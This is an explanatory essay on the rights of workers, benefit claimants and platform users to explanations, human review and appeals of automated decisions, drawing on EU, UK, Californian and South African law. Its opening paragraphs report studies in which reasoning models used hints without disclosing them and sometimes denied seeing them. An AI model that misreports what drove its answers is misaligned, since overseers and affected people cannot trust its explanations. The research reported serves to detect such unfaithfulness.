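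To test whether a model's explanation discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where reasoning models denied seeing hints that they had used in their answers.

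Those two models date from early 2025, and the evidence isn't all negative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. It also cites work showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Flagging nine missing hours probably requires little reasoning, so the reasoning written for it may be less faithful. The percentages are also uncertain because the measured rate can depend on the classifier that labels the reasoning, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) discusses. *Lie to Me* (2026) makes its raw outputs and annotations public, so others can check the labels.

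Workplace files can contain something much like a hint. Suppose the clerk's file includes a supervisor's comment that she "has been slacking for months". A different paper titled *Position*, which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes how to test a model's explanation by changing the factor listed as decisive and checking whether the verdict changes as the reasoning implies. The employer could rerun the case 20 times with the missing hours filled in. If the model still flags her 17 times, the stated reason did not drive the verdict. If removing the supervisor's comment cuts the flags to three, the comment probably drove it.

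An unfaithful reason can still be a good one, since nine hours are missing from the log. A reviewer can check that against the evidence without knowing how the model reached its decision. But the employer should be bound by the reason it gives. If the clerk accounts for the missing hours, the employer should cancel the flag. If it wants to rely on a different reason, it should give her new notice. Otherwise it could have the model write a new reason every time she refuted the last one.

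### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that an organization processes about them. For the clerk, this would include the activity log, where she might find a record of the outage. At least when a decision is fully automated and seriously affects someone, the article also requires the organization to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

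In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the company's answer.

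The Court of Justice of the EU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation is meant to let people give their side and contest the decision. The court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

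That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so an employer might try to comply by telling the clerk only about the 40 minutes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue this would be inadequate. They say the GDPR arguably also covers what-if access and information about disagreement between models, and they link overruling evidence to the right to express one's point of view. The ruling emphasizes contesting decisions, which supports the spirit of their reading, but it does not order either kind of access.

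Employers could also prevent some disputes by explaining their systems before those systems flag anyone. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends a public register that gives the source and importance of each input. It also warns against hiding data behind inferred measures. For instance, an "engagement score" could conceal that the software counts only keystrokes and ignores phone calls.

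Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like Article 26, Article 86 relies on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers the clerk's case. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

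The start date of Article 86's right to an explanation is unclear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. A worker could argue that the right already exists, while an employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

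### Other people's data and company secrets

A full answer to the clerk might expose her colleagues' timesheets or the employer's trade secrets, but much of the evidence she needs would reveal neither. Her activity log and the outage record concern her own work, and she already has the attendance list. The employer can also tell her that 38 of 100 models cleared her without showing her the models.

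Comparisons with colleagues are harder, because in a team of six, people may be identifiable even without names. What-if access can also reveal the model itself. The clerk's model has only three unknown numbers, so three well-chosen scores would reveal the whole formula, and 50 would reveal a linear model with 49 features. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a model with many features, which is probably true of more complicated models. An employer worried about revealing its model could return only "flag" or "no flag", or limit the tests to corrections the clerk can document.

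The EU court dealt with both problems in the Austrian case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general bar on access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. This is better for the person than the outcome in Houston because someone independent can check the decision itself. The Houston judge suggested dropping the policy and leaving the vendor's secrets intact.

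A judge who sees the formula still won't know about the training course, so the clerk needs to know at least the substance of the case against her. The employer can withhold a colleague's name and the exact weights and still tell her which hours it disputes and where the data came from. If even that would reveal too much, the employer should find other evidence before dismissing her.

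## When a person's involvement counts as human review

If the clerk objects that software decided her case, her employer may answer that a manager approved the flag. The approval protects her only if the manager could realistically have refused it. Human review requires four things:

- **Independent information.** The reviewer can get evidence beyond the system's output, including the flagged person's side of the story.
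- **Time.** The reviewer has long enough to read it.
- **Competence.** The reviewer understands the rule, the conduct and the mistakes the system tends to make.
- **Authority.** The reviewer can reject the flag without asking permission or suffering for it.

An experienced manager with a free afternoon and full authority still can't clear the clerk if the file contains only her score.

### Two doubtful reviewers

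A manager who clicks "approve" on 200 flags an hour has 18 seconds for each. That may be enough to judge an account that has posted the same advertisement 500 times, but it is too short to read a week of activity logs. Ben Green, a public-policy professor at the University of Michigan, gives heavy caseloads as one reason human oversight of systems like Gmail's spam protection can fail, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

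Slower review need not cost much. In the earlier example of a million benefit claimants, the detector produced 14,450 flags. The fast manager would get through them in about 72 hours. Spending six minutes on each would take 1,445 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $58,000. That is $4 a flag, and each flag puts a benefit of $800 a month at risk.

It is harder to say whether someone who sees only the system's numbers counts as reviewing the case. The clerk's manager would see nine missing hours, four edits and a score of 0.84. The manager could confirm that the sum is correct but would not learn about the training course.

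If a reviewer approves a share *u* of correct flags and a share *v* of wrong ones, the reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a flag is right by *u*/*v*. Suppose the benefit agency's reviewers look only at the data behind each flag, and approve 98 percent of the correct flags and 95 percent of the wrong ones. About 32 percent of the approved flags will be right, compared with 31 percent of all flags before review. If the reviewers phone claimants first, and approve 95 percent of the correct flags but only 20 percent of the wrong ones, about 68 percent of the approved flags will be right.

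Sometimes a reviewer needs only the material the system had. A person who reads the crime novelist's conversation may see that she is writing fiction even if the model did not, because the dispute is about what her words mean. The clerk's dispute is about facts missing from the file, so a reviewer would need information from elsewhere.

### Whether people correct a machine's mistakes

Reviewers can have all the evidence they need and still fail to correct a machine's errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants made fewer corrections when correcting a label took extra work. Those who were more skeptical of AI overlooked fewer errors, and people aged 35 and over corrected more than those aged 18 to 34. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that automation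 bias persists with newer tools, but adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

If a review screen lets reviewers approve a flag with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, tired reviewers will approve more flags. *Bias in the Loop* recommends making the workload the same whatever the AI has suggested. For example, an employer could require two sentences of reasons whether the reviewer approves or rejects the flag.

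AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that Nevada planned to use in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the documents, with the aim of cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft or, if they disagreed with it, revise it and have the department investigate the discrepancy. The investigations might well improve the tool, but a referee with a long list of cases would soon notice that agreeing was less trouble.

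People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gave participants an image task and AI recommendations that they knew were 85 percent accurate. Participants in the treatment group followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often because they were concerned about how they would look. Their accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 percent, because the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Reviewers could become less accurate in a similar way if their employer tells them to prove their independence by rejecting more flags.

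Judges seem to follow some algorithmic recommendations and reject others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a study in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70 percent of the time. In an older laboratory experiment, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

These studies don't directly test human review of conduct judgments. Labeling images and predicting a defendant's behavior differ from deciding whether a clerk padded her hours, and the participants generally couldn't phone anyone to ask questions. Michigan's fraud findings are more relevant. The state later reversed 44 percent of the findings that involved both software and an investigator, about half the reversal rate for those made by software alone. The investigators may have had easier cases, but the gap suggests that they helped.

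Lawmakers began relying on human oversight well before most of this evidence existed. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that prescribed it and concluded that people could not do what the policies asked. Green also argued that the policies made faulty systems look legitimate. The newer experiments support the narrower conclusion that reviewers' performance depends a good deal on who they are and how the work is set up. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard in American government.

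### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, one of the provisions behind the Uber fine, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behavior solely on automated processing.

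Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" would make the right easy to evade if any click counted as human involvement. European data-protection authorities addressed this in guidelines issued in 2017. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report for London councils, explains that the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless the human intervention is meaningful and not just a token gesture.

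The Court of Justice of the EU considered another way to avoid Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

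The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog noted that it had been far from obvious that a score could count as a decision. The main reason for the ruling was that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic to the woman, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a deployer can violate it even if nobody complains.

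Suppose a software vendor scores the clerk's timesheets, and her employer dismisses nearly everyone above 0.80 after a manager signs a form. The vendor's score would probably be a decision under this ruling, despite the signature. The court didn't say how often a customer must follow a score to draw strongly on it, or whether the same reasoning applies when the employer runs the software and also signs the form, although the worry about evasion is much the same.

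How often people follow a score is also an imperfect sign of whether they think about it. If 95 percent of a system's flags are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 95 percent of them, which is close to the approval rate of someone who approves everything.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. The new articles, in *Rights of the data subject*, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The law now generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records, or rely on one legal basis that organizations can use without weighing the effect on the people concerned. Article 22C requires the deployer of a significant solely automated decision to give the person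 information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The articles don't define "meaningful". Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify kinds of cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A government could use this power to accept or exclude reviews like those by the manager who has 18 seconds per flag.

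The data-protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more specific. The person involved should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. They must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't sufficient. Reviewing a penalty only when someone appeals therefore doesn't make the original decision human. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming.

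The ICO gives a surprisingly lenient example of meaningful involvement, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a human resources manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning. The manager apparently hasn't asked whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to come in late. That may be tolerable for a mild warning, but the same review before a dismissal would leave out the evidence most likely to matter.

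The draft also says that software isn't making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That is sensible for payment cards, but a benefits agency could use the same argument to claim that it needs no safeguards when it cuts people off under a rule like Indiana's, which treated a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate.

British and European law both have the odd side effect of giving the strongest rights to people whose cases nobody reviewed, so a deployer that adds a barely adequate human review has lighter obligations. On paper, the clerk could have a firmer right to contest her flag if her manager had never looked at it.

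### What an official has to find out first

British public authorities have another duty when software only advises. They must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but it had little time to run the selection and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education minister ordered the council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to abolish selection, but hadn't established whether the council could manage without the teachers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him.

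In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An official who stops a benefit because of a flag, without ever asking how often the flags are wrong, hasn't done this. In the example above, 69 percent of the flags are wrong, and it is hard to see how an official who knew that could rationally rely on the flag alone. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from.

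Courts apply the duty to investigate leniently. A 2014 case held that the authority mainly decides how much to investigate, and that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore suggests stricter review where AI threatens important interests. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about it. Craig's approach would probably protect claimants better, because an agency that has made a few cursory inquiries may well win under the existing standard.

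According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an official with the power to choose among several outcomes acts unlawfully by considering only whether to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. If the rules allow a warning or a repayment plan, the official's screen should offer those as well as an "approve" button. These duties apply to public bodies, so they would not help a clerk who works for a private company.

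### California's SB 947

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, covers public and private employers and takes effect on July 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

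This gives the reviewer unusually strong authority, because a manager who wants to dismiss the clerk can't simply overrule a reviewer who finds the flag misleading. The requirement for independent information is much weaker, because the reviewer may corroborate the flag with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may instead use the data that produced it. The clerk's reviewer would have to check the activity log behind the score of 0.84, which might show a network outage, but the law wouldn't require the reviewer to call the course instructor.

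An employer that relied primarily on the system must also send the employee a separate notice in plain language. It has to say:

1. that the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
2. that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
3. whom to contact for more information, and that the employee can get a description of their own data that the system used;
4. that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using these rights.

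The notice arrives with the decision, and it needn't say what the employee did wrong or what the reviewer found. The clerk could get a compliant notice and still not know which nine hours her employer disputes. She could ask for a description of her data, but by then she would have lost her job.

The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers can say that the software was only one factor. The law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of properly reviewing many dismissals, but prosecutors can also ask a court for injunctions and punitive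 damages.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have covered hiring as well as firing and discipline, and contractors as well as employees, according to Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill*. HR Dive quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips gives basic scheduling software as an example in *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. Newsom also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover some of the same uses, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

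The objection about notices was reasonable, and SB 947 addresses it by requiring a notice only after a disciplinary or termination decision that relied primarily on the software. But the bill lost other protections before it passed. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, let workers sue for damages, and entitled them to a copy of 12 months of their data. The final law covers employees, leaves enforcement to officials, and entitles employees only to a description of the data. It would probably not protect a ride-hailing driver who is legally classified as a contractor.

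| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data | No sole reliance, and a person must corroborate if reliance is primary |
| A manager who approves 200 flags an hour | Probably a token gesture | Probably not meaningful under the ICO's draft | No minimum time, but the manager has to corroborate each decision |
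| A reviewer who sees only the system's data | The article doesn't say | Can be enough under the ICO's draft | Expressly allowed |

### Whether the decision has to be human

All these rules assume that involving a person makes a decision better or fairer. Aziz Huq (2020) examines that assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision*. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for a right to a human decision inadequate and instead proposes a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

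Some of the evidence supports his view. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. In a study of sentencing, judges' departures from algorithmic advice varied with the defendant's race, and Black defendants received longer sentences. A reviewer with the power to reject flags might use it only for people who seem familiar.

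Whether review helps depends on the detector as well as the reviewer. Suppose there are *F* wrong flags and *T* correct ones, and the reviewer rejects a share *r* of the wrong flags and *k* of the correct ones. If one wrongful penalty is as bad as *w* missed offenders, review reduces the total harm when

*w* × *r* × *F* > *k* × *T*

A careful reviewer might reject 80 percent of the wrong flags and 5 percent of the correct ones. With the benefit agency's original detector, this reviewer would spare 7,960 innocent people and let 225 offenders go. With the much better detector considered earlier, which wrongly flags 237 people, the reviewer would spare 190 innocent people and still let 225 offenders go. A careless reviewer who rejected a fifth of the better detector's flags at random would spare 47 innocent people and let 900 offenders go, or 19 for each person spared. So Aziz Huq's argument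 gets stronger as detectors improve, unless the reviewers improve too.

A reviewer may do better than the machine if they can get information that it lacks, such as the clerk's attendance list. *Man and machine* also reports a 2025 study in which a minority of judges did better than the algorithm. A model trained with additional information was better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the less successful judges' decisions, which suggests that the better judges were using that information well.

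*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also raises a moral objection to replacing human judgment. It argues that flaws in human decisions don't show that automated ones would be better, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This objection is strongest when the facts are settled and the question is what to do about them. If a clerk padded her hours while caring for a dying parent, her employer has to decide how much mercy she deserves, and a system with a lower error rate doesn't settle that question.

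Other critics agree that the right has disappointed but want a different replacement. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed at everything from accuracy to dignity, and proposes that the law foster people's agency by means other than a human in the loop. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight concentrates on the operator, although it matters more whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest, modeled on due process, in addition to general regulation of the systems.

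A right to contest is also easier for one person to use than a right to better decisions. The clerk can prove that she was at a training course, but she has no way to prove that her employer's software makes more mistakes than its managers would, and the software may make fewer.

A capable AI system could do some of the reviewer's work, such as asking the clerk for her account, contacting the instructor and comparing the attendance list with the log, and it would never be short of time. If it did this reliably and had the power to cancel flags, accuracy would be a much weaker reason to have a human reviewer. There would still be a case for having a manager read the system's findings before dismissing the clerk, sign the reasons, and answer for them if she challenges the decision.

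## Appeals for workers, benefit claimants and users

Suppose the manager signs the clerk's dismissal without hearing about the training course. The clerk can still get her job back if she appeals and someone reads the attendance list. But an appeal has several parts, and a failure in any one of them can stop her from getting it back.

| Part of the appeal | How it could fail the clerk |
|---|---|
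| Access | The dismissal locks her out of the staff website that hosts the appeal form |
| Deadline | She has five days, and the course instructor is away for two weeks |
| Penalty in the meantime | Her pay stops at once, and she has to take another job before the hearing |
| Burden of proof | She has to prove that she was working, although the employer holds the logs |
| New evidence | The panel considers only what was in the file when the system flagged her |
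| Independent decider | The manager who signed the dismissal also hears the appeal |
| Power to reverse | The panel agrees with her but can only advise the manager |
| Repair | She gets her job back without the lost pay, and the fraud finding stays on her record |
| Correction for others | The system goes on flagging everyone who attends a course |

Small failures at each stage of an appeal add up. If access, the deadline, the evidence, the decision and its implementation each go right for 80 percent of wrongly flagged people, independently of one another, only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, will get their penalty reversed. Making one stage perfect raises that to 41 percent. If one stage almost always fails, improving the others will help almost no one.

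Whether to hold off the penalty during the appeal depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the flag is right, *H* the harm that waiting under the penalty does to an innocent person, and *G* the harm a guilty person could do while free of it, the deployer should hold off when

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *G*

Suppose the app suspects a driver of padding fares with detours. If *p* is 0.7, a week without work costs him $900, and he could overcharge passengers by $60 in that week, the expected loss is $270 if the company suspends him and $42 if it doesn't, so he should keep driving. If a passenger says he threatened her with a knife, *G* is so large that the company should keep him off the app even if it doubts the story. It can pay his lost earnings if the appeal clears him.

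The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Robodebt put that burden on benefit recipients, some of whom no longer had their payslips. A better rule puts it on whoever could most easily have kept the evidence. It is fair to ask the clerk for the attendance list, but the employer should lose if it has deleted the activity log.

### Drivers and couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million. Under the directive, only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Article 11 then sets out a review:

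1. The platform gives written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing an account, at the latest on the day this takes effect.
2. The worker can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person at the platform.
3. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform corrects it or, if that is impossible, pays compensation.
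5. The platform takes steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the software or giving it up.

Few appeal procedures include anything like the fifth step, but a 2020 ruling in Bologna shows why it is useful. The court found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. A rider who appealed over one lost shift might have won it back and then lost the next one for the same reason.

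Under Article 11, the platform reviews its own decision and does not have to keep the worker's account open while it does so. It must correct decisions that infringe the worker's rights, but it might argue that an honest mistake about a detour did not infringe any.

Most drivers can't use these rights yet. A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). *Only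 four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the implementation to weaken existing labor law.

Until a country writes the directive into national law, a driver there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The Court of Justice of the EU can fine governments that are late, but this doesn't give drivers a way to appeal. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch note that the court fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

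Seattle's ordinance on deactivating app-based workers, in force since January 2025, handles the timing better. A company must usually give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, but it can act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct. The worker has 90 days from receiving the notice to challenge the decision. The company then has 14 days to respond, in a statement certified by someone with the authority to reinstate the worker. A driver who objects on the first day could have an answer before losing any income. As in the EU, the company itself conducts the first review.

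A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas suggests that many deactivations would not survive a proper review. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Appeals after deactivation also come too late to prevent some harms. Simet and Bacciarelli describe drivers in a dozen countries who accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

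### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults who have almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the grant as the country's first large social grant to become fully digital. Its software decides who is eligible and doesn't formally accuse anyone, but in practice it tests whether applicants told the truth about having no money. The vetting works like this:

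1. The applicant fills in an online form, declares that they have insufficient means, and says what money they received in the past month.
2. Software looks for the applicant in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs.
3. A check with the applicant's bank shows how much money came into the account that month.
4. If the total is above R624, the agency refuses the grant. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank check prevails.

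Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check registers the R700, and she loses that month's grant. She can appeal only online, within 90 days, and she may not submit anything she left out of her application. The application form had no place for a receipt or explanation, so the tribunal never learns about the medicine.

People wrongly listed in the databases faced the same obstacle. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a Pretoria High Court case, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The databases still listed people who no longer had the job or student aid in question, and the agency refused applicants without finding out why they were listed.

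The government's appeal against that judgment reached the Supreme Court of Appeal on August 25, 2026. The applicants' lawyer said then that people file about a million appeals over the grant every month and lose 99 percent of them, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic*). He also cited estimates that the databases wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. The refusals are weak evidence of whether people deserved the grant, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same record will nearly always give the same result.

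The government's lawyer replied that applicants learn why they were refused and can correct the database themselves. Twala had already called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for the state's records. A correction also wouldn't help the woman with the medicine, because her record accurately shows that the R700 arrived.

Twala ruled that the online-only application, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He changed the appeal rule by deleting the word "not", so that people may submit new evidence. He also held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, which would exclude the brother's R700.

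The National Treasury had instead called the bank check the most reliable proof of income available, and was willing to let a broader appeal catch the mistakes. Twala answered that the wait would harm people who needed the grant. His concern is convincing when the money is for food, though the state needs some way to check incomes, as he accepted. It could keep the bank check and, when the total is too high, ask the applicant about the deposits before refusing the grant. This might make many of the appeals unnecessary.

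Even among approved applicants, 10 to 15 percent went unpaid each month. Twala ordered the agency to investigate the delays and produce a plan within four months. The state had asked for about two years to fix the problem.

The appeal judges also seemed troubled by the online-only rule. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, one asked whether "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" should have to apply that way. Government lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks in the agency's offices, but the applicants' lawyer said these were only being piloted in some offices. The court had still not ruled by late November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant. An appeal in South Africa normally suspends the judgment, so the state can keep applying its rules until the appeal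 is decided, while applicants who appeal go without the money in the meantime.

### The Digital Services Act

Social media users in the EU have two levels of appeal under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user which rule and facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows it was unjustified. It can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

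Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decisions. A researcher interviewed by Tech Policy Press (2025) compared these decisions to advice.

At the first level, where users appeal to the platform itself, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than under laws against illegal content. So the DSA mostly helps people hold companies to their own rules, which is another example of Fuller's congruence. However, the total combines hidden comments with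 closed accounts and doesn't show how many banned users regained access.

The crime novelist would probably get little help from either level, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to services that spread users' material to the public, and her conversation with the chatbot was private.

### Suspended accounts and default decisions

The largest published set of outside rulings comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes involving Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the review panel Meta created. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed material and checks it against the platform's policies. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor.

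Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Centre reviewed the material and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The Centre reviewed the material and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The platform didn't supply the material, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

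Suspended users fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 disputes that the Centre could accept, but platforms supplied the material behind the suspension in fewer than 150 of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes, or about 2 percent. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, although the user had given all the agreed details, and sometimes sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

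A default decision rightly puts the burden of proof on the platform, which has the evidence and loses if it won't show it. But the user gains very little. Nobody has examined what they posted, the platform can leave the account closed, and the Centre takes 65 days on average to issue a decision. The Centre reports getting messages from frustrated users every week.

The defaults also don't prove that the platforms made mistakes. The Centre disagreed with the platform in only 35 percent of the few suspensions it could review. It ruled against one user in the Netherlands who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The suspensions it reviewed may not be typical either, since they are the ones for which platforms were able and willing to send material.

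Some platforms follow dispute bodies' rulings far more often than others. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of them. TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Users got what they had asked for in 69 percent of cases against TikTok, 53 percent against LinkedIn and fewer than 7 percent against Meta. The researchers have an interest in the success of such bodies, but the gap between companies is too wide for that interest to explain. The Commission's statement that the bodies are "restoring content and accounts" overstates their role, since only the platform can do that.

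If a platform fails to produce its evidence, regulators could require it to reopen the account until it does. Scammers would then file disputes just to get back online. A narrower rule would let users log in to save their photos and contacts but not post, which would give scammers little and return some of what innocent users have lost.

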